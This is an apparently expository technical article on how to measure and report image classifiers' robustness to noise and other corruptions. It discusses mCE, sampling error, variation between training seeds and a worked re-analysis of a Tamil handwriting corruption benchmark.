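| Worst-case drop | How bad is the worst tested condition? | 18 points | 72 points |
| Severe-failure rate | How many conditions cause a serious loss? | 100% | 25% |
| mCE | How many errors does the model make under corruption, compared with the reference? | 50 | 50 |
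| Relative mCE | How much does corruption add to its errors, compared with the reference? | 60 | 60 |

All three averages are the same for both models. Only the worst-case drop and the severe-failure rate tell them apart.

### The ImageNet-C results of 2019

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks that had trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. The table shows five of them.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
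|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 is an average of corruption errors that range from 57 for brightness to 89 for glass blur. Each is a percentage of AlexNet's error on the same corruption, so the highest isn't necessarily for the corruption that does the most damage. Multiplying by AlexNet's published error gives ResNet-50's own error, which is about 32% for brightness, 74% for glass blur and 77% for impulse noise. Impulse noise was therefore harder for ResNet-50 than glass blur, but its corruption error is lower, at 83, because AlexNet's error rose even more from glass blur to impulse noise.

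The same calculation shows why mCE fell from AlexNet to ResNet-50 while relative mCE did not. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, error fell 18 points, from 79% for AlexNet to about 61% for ResNet-50. Error on clean images fell nearly 20 points, so corruption added slightly more to ResNet-50's error (about 37 points) than to AlexNet's (about 35). Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the improvement in mCE came mostly from better accuracy in general, and that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

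This conclusion depends on counting the loss in percentage points. AlexNet's clean accuracy was only 56.5%, so it had fewer points to lose, and impulse noise removed 49 of them. Measured by the share of clean accuracy retained, ResNet-50 did clearly better, keeping about 51% on average compared with AlexNet's 37%. Relative mCE favours weak models, and a model that guesses even on clean images would get a perfect score of zero, so the metric should always appear next to clean accuracy.

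The conclusion also did not hold for every network in the study. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but had a lower mCE and a lower relative mCE. ResNeXt-101 improved on both scores by a wide margin.

### Where models stand now

More recent models have much lower scores. *DINOv3* (2025) compared large pretrained models by training only a final layer to sort their features into the ImageNet classes. The table shows four of these models.

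| Model | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |

DINOv3's mCE of 19.6 corresponds to an average error of roughly 15%, compared with 11.6% on clean images. Corruption raises its error by about 4 points on average, compared with about 37 for ResNet-50, so the progress since 2019 goes well beyond better clean accuracy. The comparison is inexact because the newer models used larger inputs, 448 or 512 pixels a side.

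Clean accuracy is still a poor predictor of how the models rank on mCE. DINOv3 and EVA-CLIP are half a point apart on clean images, but EVA-CLIP's mCE is about 70% higher. The table contains only averages, so it can't show whether any of these models collapses under a particular corruption.

### How the reference model can decide the result

mCE divides a model's error on each corruption by the reference network's error, so a corruption that the reference handles well has a large influence on the score. Here are models A and B again, scored against three reference networks that each have an average error of 40%.

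| Reference's error under noises 1 to 4 | mCE of model A | mCE of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 40%, 40% | 50 | 50 |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 10% | 80 | 188 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 85% | 66 | 28 |

Model B looks more than twice as bad as model A with the second reference and more than twice as good with the third, even though neither model has changed.

With AlexNet as the reference, the weights differ less but still noticeably. AlexNet's average error was 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise, so one extra point of error under brightness adds 1.6 times as much to mCE as one under impulse noise. In relative mCE the factor is 3.8, because brightness added only 13 points to AlexNet's error and impulse noise added 49. The small network SqueezeNet had a relative corruption error as high as 229 for JPEG compression, mainly because JPEG compression added only 17 points to AlexNet's error.

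Other suites use other references, so their mCE values are on different scales. Preethi and colleagues divide by the errors of VGG16-BN, which are low under Gaussian noise, so MnasNet's collapse under that noise dominates its mCE. Saxena and colleagues use the model with the lowest clean accuracy on each question set as the reference. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any reference will do, even one that is always wrong, in which case mCE is the average error. That version is easy to understand and weights all corruptions equally, so it is usually the better choice for a new suite. A tester who uses a real model as the reference should publish its error for every corruption so readers can undo the division.

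### Why rank changes mislead

Another way to score robustness is to rank the models by clean accuracy, rank them again under noise, and see which ones rise. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* for 1,174 pretrained models, using Gaussian noise with σ between 0.2 and 0.44. One vision transformer's accuracy fell from 74.9% to 58.4%, yet it rose 506 places in the ranking. A larger one lost far less accuracy, falling from 85.8% to 76.6%, but rose only 86 places.

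The larger model started in 141st place, so it could rise by at most 140 places. Also, more than 400 models have clean accuracies between 81.1% and 84.5%, or about 120 per percentage point, so a small difference in accuracy can mean a large difference in rank.

Kim and colleagues defend the method by deriving that, if accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as noise gets stronger, a model's rise in rank equals the number of models it overtakes by losing accuracy more slowly, minus the number that overtake it. They warn against interpreting the size of a single rank change, and instead compare pairs of models that differ in one design choice.

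Even such pairs can mislead. One pair consists of two versions of the same transformer, with patches 32 and 16 pixels wide. Their losses were almost the same, 16.5 and 16.9 points, and the version with small patches was more accurate both with and without noise. Yet the version with large patches rose 506 places and the other 375. Rank changes are useful for finding models that deserve a closer look, but conclusions should be based on the accuracies themselves.

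### The sampling error of an accuracy

A test set is a sample, and another sample of similar images would give a slightly different accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for tests of language models, and the same formulas apply to image classifiers. For an accuracy *a* measured on *n* independent images, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}},$$

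and the 95% confidence interval is *a* ± 1.96 SE. At 80% accuracy, 1,000 images give an interval of ±2.5 points. Narrowing it to ±1 point takes about 6,150 images.

ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs allow much greater precision, though not enough to separate the closest models. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports 82.9% accuracy for the best network it tested (interval 82.5% to 83.2%) and 82.7% for the next (82.4% to 83.1%). The two swapped places on a newly collected test set. An interval that wide covers about 85 places in the crowded middle of the ranking by Kim and colleagues.

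Sampling error hardly matters for a collapse from 98% to 26%, but it can distort the severe-failure rate when clean accuracy is low. In the harder question set used by Saxena and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B answered 33% of 532 uncorrupted questions correctly. A loss of 3.3 points therefore counted as severe, while the standard error of the clean accuracy alone was 2 points. All 133 drops were measured from that same clean accuracy, so if it was too high by chance, every drop was too large. Some of the model's 36 severe failures may well be due to chance.

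A corruption suite also contains many versions of each photograph, and a photograph that is hard in one condition is probably hard in others. Treating all the versions as independent makes the standard error too small. Miller found that correcting for related questions in language tests could triple the standard error. The simplest remedy is to average each photograph's results over all conditions, then calculate the standard error across photographs.

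### Comparing two models on the same images

When two models see the same noisy images, comparing their separate confidence intervals wastes information. Both will find some images easy and others hard, and these shared results cancel out in the difference. Only the images on which exactly one model is right affect the comparison. If *n*<sub>A</sub> is the number that only model A gets right and *n*<sub>B</sub> the number that only model B gets right, the difference in accuracy and its standard error are

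$$d=\frac{n_A-n_B}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(d)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{n_A+n_B}{n}-d^2\right)}.$$

Suppose two models score 80% and 77% on the same 1,000 noisy images. Both are right on 740 images, only the first is right on 60, and only the second is right on 30. The difference is 3 points with a standard error of 0.94, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 4.9 points. The first model is very probably better on images of this kind. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from different images would give a standard error of 1.84 and an interval from −0.6 to 6.6, which includes zero, so we couldn't tell which model is better.

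The same formula gives the error of an accuracy drop, since the clean and noisy versions of each image also form a pair. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that one error bar per model is not, in general, enough for every comparison in a ranking. Testers should therefore publish per-image results so that others can make the paired comparisons they need.

Each of these intervals describes one trained model and does not cover variation between training runs. A second run of the same training may give a model with quite different accuracy under noise.

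### A minimum reporting table

A noise test report should give at least the clean accuracy, the accuracy for each type and severity of noise, the chance level, and the spread across training runs. The invented example below is for a classifier with ten equally common classes, tested on 10,000 images. Each cell gives the mean accuracy in per cent over five training runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

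Clean accuracy: 97.1 (96.9–97.3). Chance level: 10.

| Noise | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 97.0 (96.8–97.2) | 96.6 (96.2–96.9) | 95.1 (94.3–95.8) | 91.7 (89.9–93.0) | 84.0 (80.2–87.1) |
| Shot | 97.0 (96.8–97.2) | 96.8 (96.5–97.1) | 96.1 (95.6–96.5) | 94.4 (93.5–95.2) | 90.3 (88.0–92.1) |
| Impulse | 95.9 (95.2–96.4) | 88.2 (81.5–92.6) | 52.4 (19.8–78.3) | 14.6 (10.1–24.9) | 10.2 (9.8–10.9) |

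The average of the 15 means is 80%, but the last row shows a collapse to chance level under impulse noise. At severity 3 the runs range from 19.8% to 78.3%, so a tester who trained the model once could have reported either a near-collapse or a moderate loss. With only a few runs, the lowest and highest values show this split more clearly than a standard deviation. If some classes are more common than others, the table should also give the accuracy of always choosing the most common class.

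## A complete test of nine handwriting classifiers

MnasNet's fall in accuracy from 97% to 0.66% comes from uTHCD-C, a benchmark that Preethi and colleagues released in October 2026. It tests nine networks under ten corruptions. The published accuracies are detailed enough for readers to recalculate the scores and see how much the ranking depends on which corruptions are included.

### The images and the training

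The images come from uTHCD (Shaffi and Hajamohidden, 2021), a public collection of 90,950 handwritten Tamil characters in 156 classes. Volunteers wrote about 30% of the characters on paper and 70% on a digital pad. The researchers scanned the paper forms, turned every pixel black or white, and filtered out isolated specks, so even the scanned characters are free of grain. They also threw away characters that people could hardly read. Their own small network labelled 87.7% of the test images correctly, or 91.1% after tuning.

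Preethi and colleagues started with nine networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They replaced each network's final layer with a new one for the 156 characters, then fine-tuned the network by continuing its training on the new images. They used the same settings for all nine, with up to 30 passes through the training images. They varied these images with small rotations, mirroring and random colour changes, but never added noise.

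The main results come from five-fold cross-validation. The researchers divided the collection into five parts with the same mix of classes, trained a fresh copy of each network on four parts, and tested it on the fifth. They did this five times, so every image was used once for testing and every published accuracy is an average over five trained copies.

The ten corruptions had these settings at severities 1 to 5:

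| Corruption | Setting | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | σ, on the 0-to-255 scale | 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 |
| Shot noise | λ | 60, 40, 25, 15, 8 |
| Impulse noise | *p* | 0.03, 0.06, 0.12, 0.18, 0.25 |
| Gaussian blur | radius in pixels | 0.7, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 5 |
| Defocus blur | radius in pixels | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| Stroke thinning | width of the redrawn stroke in pixels | 9, 7, 3, 1, 1 |
| Elastic distortion | largest shift in pixels | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
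| Pixelation | reduced size, as a share of the original | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.33, 0.2 |
| Contrast | share of contrast kept | 0.7, 0.5, 0.35, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Scale | intermediate width in pixels | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 |

### Gaussian noise separates the networks

The next table compares accuracy on clean images with accuracy under Gaussian noise at σ = 30. The last column gives the computation per image, in billions of multiply-and-add operations.

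| Network | Clean | σ = 30 | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 97.82% | 97.81% | 4.47 |
| EfficientNet | 97.77% | 84.69% | 0.38 |
| RegNet | 97.73% | 68.35% | 0.41 |
| Swin | 97.57% | 97.57% | 4.50 |
| ShuffleNet | 97.27% | 11.16% | 0.04 |
| MnasNet | 97.11% | 0.66% | 0.10 |
| VGG16-BN | 97.00% | 96.44% | 15.48 |
| GoogLeNet | 96.33% | 94.71% | 1.50 |
| SqueezeNet | 95.74% | 94.91% | 0.75 |

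All nine networks are within 2.1 points of each other in accuracy on clean images, but under noise the gap between the best and the worst is 97 points. SqueezeNet has the lowest accuracy on clean images but ranks fourth under noise, while EfficientNet drops from second to sixth.

MnasNet must already have collapsed at σ = 10, the weakest setting, which is half as strong as the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It averaged 0.8% over the five severities, so the five accuracies add up to about 4%. Accuracy at σ = 30 was 0.66%, so accuracy at σ = 10 cannot have been much above 3%. ShuffleNet failed more gradually, averaging 25.7% over the five severities. If its accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew, it averaged at least 47% over σ = 10 and σ = 20.

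An unlucky training run cannot explain MnasNet's result either, because the five copies averaged 0.66%, which means none scored above 3.3%. However, all five started from the same ImageNet weights, so the weakness may predate their training on Tamil characters.

MnasNet's small size is also a poor explanation, because SqueezeNet has fewer weights (0.81 million against 1.14 million) and lost less than a point. The amount of computation fits the results better. The four networks that use less than 0.5 billion operations lost between 13 and 96 points, and the other five lost less than two. But this is at most a clue, because there are only nine networks and they differ in many other ways.

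### Impulse noise defeats every network

The full results show how much the classifiers' ranking changes from one corruption to the next. Each figure is the percentage accuracy, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | ConvNeXt | Swin | EfficientNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16-BN | SqueezeNet | RegNet | ShuffleNet | MnasNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 97.3 | 93.3 | 71.5 | 90.0 | 86.1 | 82.2 | 59.3 | 25.7 | 0.8 |
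| Shot noise | 93.7 | 81.1 | 58.2 | 76.9 | 66.0 | 60.6 | 26.8 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| Impulse noise | 22.9 | 14.2 | 13.4 | 14.5 | 11.1 | 5.7 | 7.9 | 9.4 | 10.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 42.0 | 45.1 | 58.5 | 43.1 | 22.9 | 43.8 | 48.1 | 55.6 | 41.2 |
| Defocus blur | 32.6 | 36.4 | 49.1 | 35.3 | 19.1 | 35.2 | 38.7 | 46.6 | 32.3 |
| Stroke thinning | 97.0 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 96.5 | 96.0 | 94.9 |
| Elastic distortion | 95.9 | 93.7 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 94.0 | 92.1 | 93.5 | 92.7 | 93.2 |
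| Pixelation | 75.7 | 76.8 | 70.1 | 62.2 | 70.5 | 66.9 | 67.1 | 69.3 | 64.9 |
| Contrast | 61.5 | 65.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 75.6 | 79.4 | 81.1 | 80.9 |
| Scale | 69.0 | 72.1 | 77.0 | 71.3 | 57.2 | 70.8 | 74.3 | 75.3 | 66.9 |

No network averaged more than 22.9% accuracy under impulse noise, including ConvNeXt, which Gaussian noise barely affected. This is partly because the impulse settings are much harsher. Almost every pixel in the images is pure black or pure white. On such a pixel, Gaussian noise has an expected squared change of σ²/2 after clipping, with σ on the 0-to-1 scale, which gives 0.0008 at severity 1 and 0.012 at severity 4. If impulse noise turns half of the affected values black and half white, as in ImageNet-C, its expected squared change is *p*/2. This gives 0.015 at severity 1, so the mildest impulse noise is stronger than Gaussian noise at severity 4.

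Impulse noise may also destroy information needed to identify a character. Shaffi and Hajamohidden point out that many Tamil characters differ only by a tiny loop or dot. At severity 1, impulse noise flips about 60 of the 4,096 values in each colour channel, and a dot in the wrong place could make one character look like another. The Tamil benchmark has no human results, so it can't show how many of the errors under strong impulse noise a person would also make.

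MnasNet did better under impulse noise (10.3%) than under Gaussian noise (0.8%), even though the mildest Gaussian setting is about 20 times weaker in squared change, so the amount of change can't explain its failure. Gaussian noise spreads faint grain over the whole image, while mild impulse noise leaves clean areas between the dots. MnasNet may depend on perfectly flat backgrounds, which all its Tamil training images had. The 10.3% is an average, so MnasNet could have scored 10% at every severity, or 49% at the mildest and chance level at the rest. The per-severity tables released with the code would show which.

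### Blur and low contrast reverse the order

ShuffleNet scored 11% under Gaussian noise at σ = 30 but beat ConvNeXt by about 14 points under both kinds of blur, where MnasNet and ConvNeXt were less than a point apart. VGG16-BN came third under the same Gaussian noise but last by a wide margin under both blurs.

ConvNeXt had the lowest accuracy of the nine networks at low contrast, averaging 61.5%. EfficientNet scored 96.8%, only a point below its clean accuracy. ConvNeXt's average is consistent with classifying nearly everything correctly at the three mildest settings and almost nothing at the two strongest. The random colour changes in training probably exposed all nine networks to some altered contrast, but the changes were the same for every network, so they don't explain EfficientNet's lead.

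Thinning and elastic distortion barely separate the networks. Every network scored above 91% on both.

### Recalculating the mean corruption error

Preethi and colleagues rank the networks by mCE, with VGG16-BN as the reference. The figures in this subsection are a recalculation from the accuracies in the table above. Because each accuracy already averages the five severities, a network's corruption error is simply its average error divided by VGG16-BN's. For MnasNet under Gaussian noise, this is

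$$\frac{100-0.8}{100-86.1}=\frac{99.2}{13.9}\approx 7.14.$$

MnasNet's ten corruption errors, in the order of the table, give

$$\frac{7.14+2.92+1.01+0.76+0.84+1.21+1.13+1.19+0.84+0.77}{10}\approx 1.78.$$

The Gaussian term alone accounts for 40% of the total. The first three terms are the noises, and the other seven average 0.96, slightly better than the reference network.

The next table does the same for all nine networks. The third column of scores averages the three noise scores into one before combining it with the scores for the other corruptions, so noise counts for an eighth of the total instead of three tenths.

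| Network | Published mCE | Recalculated, all ten | Noises count as one | Without noises | Mean accuracy, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 68.8% |
| Swin | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 67.5% |
| EfficientNet | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 68.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 65.5% |
| VGG16-BN | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 60.0% |
| SqueezeNet | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 62.7% |
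| RegNet | 1.25 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 59.2% |
| ShuffleNet | 1.55 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 55.6% |
| MnasNet | 1.85 | 1.78 | 1.30 | 0.96 | 48.6% |

The recalculated scores are close to the published ones. The small differences probably arise because the published scores are averages of the mCE of the five folds, while the recalculated scores use accuracies already averaged over the folds.

ConvNeXt leads only if the three noises count separately. If they count as one, EfficientNet leads. If they are excluded, ShuffleNet rises from eighth to second, and GoogLeNet falls from fourth to last. Earlier work on overlapping corruptions found that the three noises test much the same weakness in photographs, which is a good reason to prefer the column where they count as one.

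The scores also depend on the choice of reference model. VGG16-BN made errors on only 4.2% of characters with thinned strokes but on 88.9% of those with impulse noise, so one extra point of error under thinning counts 21 times as much as one under impulse noise. GoogLeNet's error was 1.8 points higher than VGG16-BN's under thinning and 20 points lower under Gaussian blur, yet the thinning result hurt its score more than the blur result helped. In plain average accuracy, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet are practically tied.

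The same problem affects speed comparisons. Preethi and colleagues found six networks that no other network beats on both speed and mCE. With the noises removed, only ShuffleNet and EfficientNet remain. ShuffleNet is the fastest of the nine, at 30,591 images per second, and only EfficientNet has a lower error. Either would probably suit blurred phone photographs, but ShuffleNet is a poor choice for images from a noisy sensor.

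### The test on unseen writers

In five-fold cross-validation, the same person's handwriting can appear in both the training and the test images. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which no writer appeared in both. They set aside 226 of the 753 writers for testing, and repeated this with three different selections. For comparison, they used one split of the same proportions in which writers could appear in both sets.

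| Network | mCE, shared writers | mCE, unseen writers |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Swin | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| EfficientNet | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| SqueezeNet | 1.13 | 1.32 |
| RegNet | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| ShuffleNet | 1.61 | 2.15 |
| MnasNet | 2.08 | 2.65 |

ConvNeXt and Swin still lead, and MnasNet and ShuffleNet are still last. EfficientNet falls behind VGG16-BN, whose mCE is 1 by definition.

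The scores don't establish that MnasNet is less robust to noise when the writers are new. Its error under Gaussian noise was already 99% in the main test and could hardly rise, so the Gaussian term in its mCE can only grow much if VGG16-BN makes fewer errors. If VGG16-BN's Gaussian error fell from 13.9% to 8%, that alone would add 0.53 to MnasNet's mCE, nearly the whole increase in the table. The accuracies would show which network changed, but the paper reports only mCE for this experiment.

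The separation also depends on correct writer labels. Shaffi and Hajamohidden give the number of volunteers as about 650 in one place and about 1,000 in another. They also collected the paper and digital samples separately, so anyone who gave both might count as two writers.

### Weak points in the design

The published averages for the scale corruption understate the differences between models, because the first two of its five steps barely change the images. EfficientNet averages 77.0% over all five steps and VGG16-BN averages 57.2%. If accuracy on the first two steps stays at about its clean level, the averages on the other three are about 63% and 31%.

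Stroke thinning has two identical strong steps, and its mildest step is also questionable. The method reduces each character to a skeleton one pixel wide and redraws it with a broader stroke. At severity 1 the new stroke is nine pixels wide, a seventh of the image's width, which may well be thicker than the original. This has little effect on the accuracies because thinning barely lowered them for any network. It matters more for mCE, where VGG16-BN's low error under thinning magnifies small differences.

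The larger gap, which Preethi and colleagues acknowledge, is that the benchmark uses one collection of isolated characters and no naturally degraded pages. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) shows how to fill this gap. Its benchmark contains 1,475 document pages, each in a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a version with real degradation, such as a phone photograph of a printout. All three versions share the same correct answers, so a tester can check whether a model's accuracy under synthetic damage predicts its accuracy under real damage.

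A model's performance on digitally degraded pages often doesn't predict its performance on pages with real degradation. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) lists the scores of seven general-purpose models on both kinds of page, on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 2.4 points on the digitally degraded pages but 12.6 on the really degraded ones. Claude Opus 5 came fifth on the digital versions and second on the real ones. These models read whole pages instead of single characters, so the scores aren't direct evidence about ConvNeXt or MnasNet, but they suggest caution about using the Tamil ranking to choose a network for real scans.

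### How to find the cause of MnasNet's collapse

The benchmark records MnasNet's collapse but includes no experiment to explain it. The following checks would narrow down the cause, starting with the cheapest.

- **Count the answers.** If MnasNet gives nearly every noisy image the same label, the noise is probably pushing its internal values far outside their normal range. Scattered answers would suggest that it still responds to the image but misreads it.
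- **Try weaker noise.** Testing σ = 1, 2 and 5 would show where the collapse begins. A uniform grey tint of the same average size should go into the same test, because clipping darkens white pixels slightly. The tint is an unlikely culprit, since MnasNet averaged 80.9% under reduced contrast.
- **Change the grain.** Adding the noise after enlarging the images instead of before, or blurring the noisy images slightly, would show whether MnasNet is sensitive to grain of a particular size.
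- **Recompute the stored normalisation statistics.** Many networks rescale their internal values using averages saved during training, which may not suit noisy images. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, recomputed them from 32 corrupted images and raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7% without retraining.
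- **Test the network before fine-tuning.** If the original MnasNet also collapses on faintly noisy photographs, the Tamil images are not to blame.
- **Start from other weights.** PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.mnasnet* offers four widths of MnasNet. Two of them, including the one in the benchmark, have weights from an older training recipe, and the other two have weights from a newer one. A collapse in only the older pair would point to the recipe.
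- **Replace the first layer.** MnasNet begins with filters only three pixels wide. Kim and colleagues found that larger filters in the stem make networks more robust to Gaussian noise, so a retrained version with a wider first layer would test this explanation.
- **Fine-tune on the noise itself.** Mu and Gilmer did this with each of their 15 digit corruptions in turn, and their small network then averaged 99.2% on the corruption it had practised. If MnasNet recovers in the same way, it has enough capacity to read noisy characters and simply never learned to.

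## Checking whether a result holds for other training runs, noises and real images

The Tamil test used five copies of each network, all started from the same ImageNet weights. It applied ten familiar corruptions and included no naturally damaged scans. Its ranking might change with networks trained from scratch, less familiar noises or pictures from a real camera, and a tester can check each of these.

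### Training the same network again

A random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training images, so two runs of the same program with different seeds end with different weights. Training pushes both networks towards the correct labels on ordinary images, so their clean accuracies are usually almost identical, but nothing pushes them towards the same behaviour on noisy images.

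In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. This is like a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, where many solutions fit and the equations give no reason to prefer one.

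Underspecification differs from a misleading cue in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted cancer in the training images, so every run would probably learn to use it, and retraining can't reveal a flaw that all runs share.

To measure the effect of the seed, the researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images, 30 times. Each of these runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random choices made during fine-tuning. The table gives the mean accuracy on clean images and on four ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

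| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The ResNet-50 runs' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much under pixelation as on clean images. The size of the test set can't explain this, since 50,000 images give a standard error of 0.18 points at that accuracy. If the 50 accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst runs were about 11 points apart. BiT varied less under pixelation but more under low contrast, so extra training data did not remove the variation between runs. Separate pretraining runs would probably have made BiT's accuracy vary more.

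Across 50 training runs, accuracy under each corruption correlated only weakly with clean accuracy and with accuracy under other corruptions. All these correlations could be due to chance, although 50 runs are too few to rule out moderate ones. Choosing the run with the best clean accuracy is therefore not a reliable way to get a robust model.

These spreads are far smaller than the differences between the two networks. BiT's lead of 36 points under pixelation is 15 times ResNet-50's standard deviation, so no plausible retraining would reverse it. BiT was larger and had far more training data, so the lead is weak evidence about architecture alone. A 2-point difference between two similar networks, each trained once, would mean very little. A tester can't use these standard deviations for Gaussian or impulse noise and has to measure new ones, because none of the four corruptions in the table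 is random noise.

### Later evidence on training runs

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) later found the same pattern. Once sampling error is removed, the accuracy of repeated ImageNet runs has a standard deviation of only 0.034 points on images like those in the training set. The runs differed by more than sampling error on other image collections, such as sketches and artworks, but a run's accuracy on one collection explained at most 14% of the variation on another.

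The spread can be much larger for other kinds of robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures the share of images for which a proof rules out any successful adversarial change within a small size limit. Across ten seeds, this share had a standard deviation of up to 28.8 points. The same runs' scores on two separate test sets correlated at 0.96 for one dataset but only 0.46 for another. A tester who picks the best of several runs should therefore measure that run again on images not used to choose it.

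*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations of medical imaging comparisons to show that variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to call one model better than another. The size of the increase is easy to estimate. Suppose a tester trains each of two networks *k* times, and their accuracies have standard deviations *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> across runs. If the test set is large enough for its sampling error to be negligible, the standard error of the difference between the two means is

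$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2}{k}}.$$

With one run per network and a standard deviation of 2.4 points for both, the standard error of the lead is 3.4 points. The lead would have to exceed about 6.7 points before it was unlikely to be due to chance in training. With five runs each, a lead of about 3.5 points is enough, even after allowing for the uncertainty in estimating standard deviations from so few runs.

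Full retraining often takes too much compute, but repeating only the fine-tuning takes much less and can still reveal a problem. D'Amour and colleagues did this ten times for a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The ten versions varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test images, and the smaller number of new-camera images did not fully explain the difference. Two of the versions had confidence scores that matched their accuracy about equally well on the four familiar camera types, but on the new camera one version's scores matched markedly better than the other's.

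### Testing on noises that nobody tuned for

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, but a network can also get better at handling a corruption by training on images that resemble it. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie trained small networks on images made by overlaying shifted or rotated copies of the same picture, which look a lot like blurred images. These networks did much better on motion-blurred images than a network with ordinary training, although none had trained on motion blur.

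To measure such resemblance, the researchers passed 100 images through a network before and after each alteration and recorded the average change in its final features. Two alterations count as similar if they change the features in a similar way. The researchers then trained networks on 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, networks whose training images were closer to the corruption by this measure tended to make fewer errors on it (rank correlation above 0.6).

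They used the same measure to build another suite, ImageNet-C-bar. From 30 new corruptions that left images recognisable, they chose the ten that were as far as possible from those in ImageNet-C. These include brown noise, a checkerboard that hides parts of the image, and bright streaks called sparkles. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training made about as many errors on the new suite as on the old one. They also fixed the selection procedure before looking at the results of any robustness method, which makes it less likely that they picked corruptions to make particular methods look bad.

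The table shows the average error of ResNet-50 trained with different augmentations. The last column, calculated from the published errors, divides each augmentation's improvement on ImageNet-C-bar by its improvement on ImageNet-C, both compared with ordinary training.

| Method | Change to the training images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | cropping and mirroring | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
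| AutoAugment | learned sequences of simple edits | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | repainting in the style of artworks | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | Gaussian noise in square patches | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| AugMix | blends of several edited copies | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| ANT | noise that a second network learns to make harmful | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| DeepAugment | output of a deliberately damaged image-processing network | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
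| DeepAugment and AugMix | both | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix were practically tied on ImageNet-C but 4.2 points apart on the new suite. Patch Gaussian had learned to handle fine grain, which three of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions add directly, and little else. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix stayed in first place, though it lost almost half of its advantage. (The last three rows come from networks that other teams had trained with different settings, so small differences between them and the rest don't mean much.)

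To check whether the new suite was just harder for any good model, Mintun and colleagues tested five networks whose robustness came mainly from sources other than augmentation, such as more training data or a different design. The networks' errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points, with no consistent increase. This supports the explanation that the augmentations had been too similar to the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

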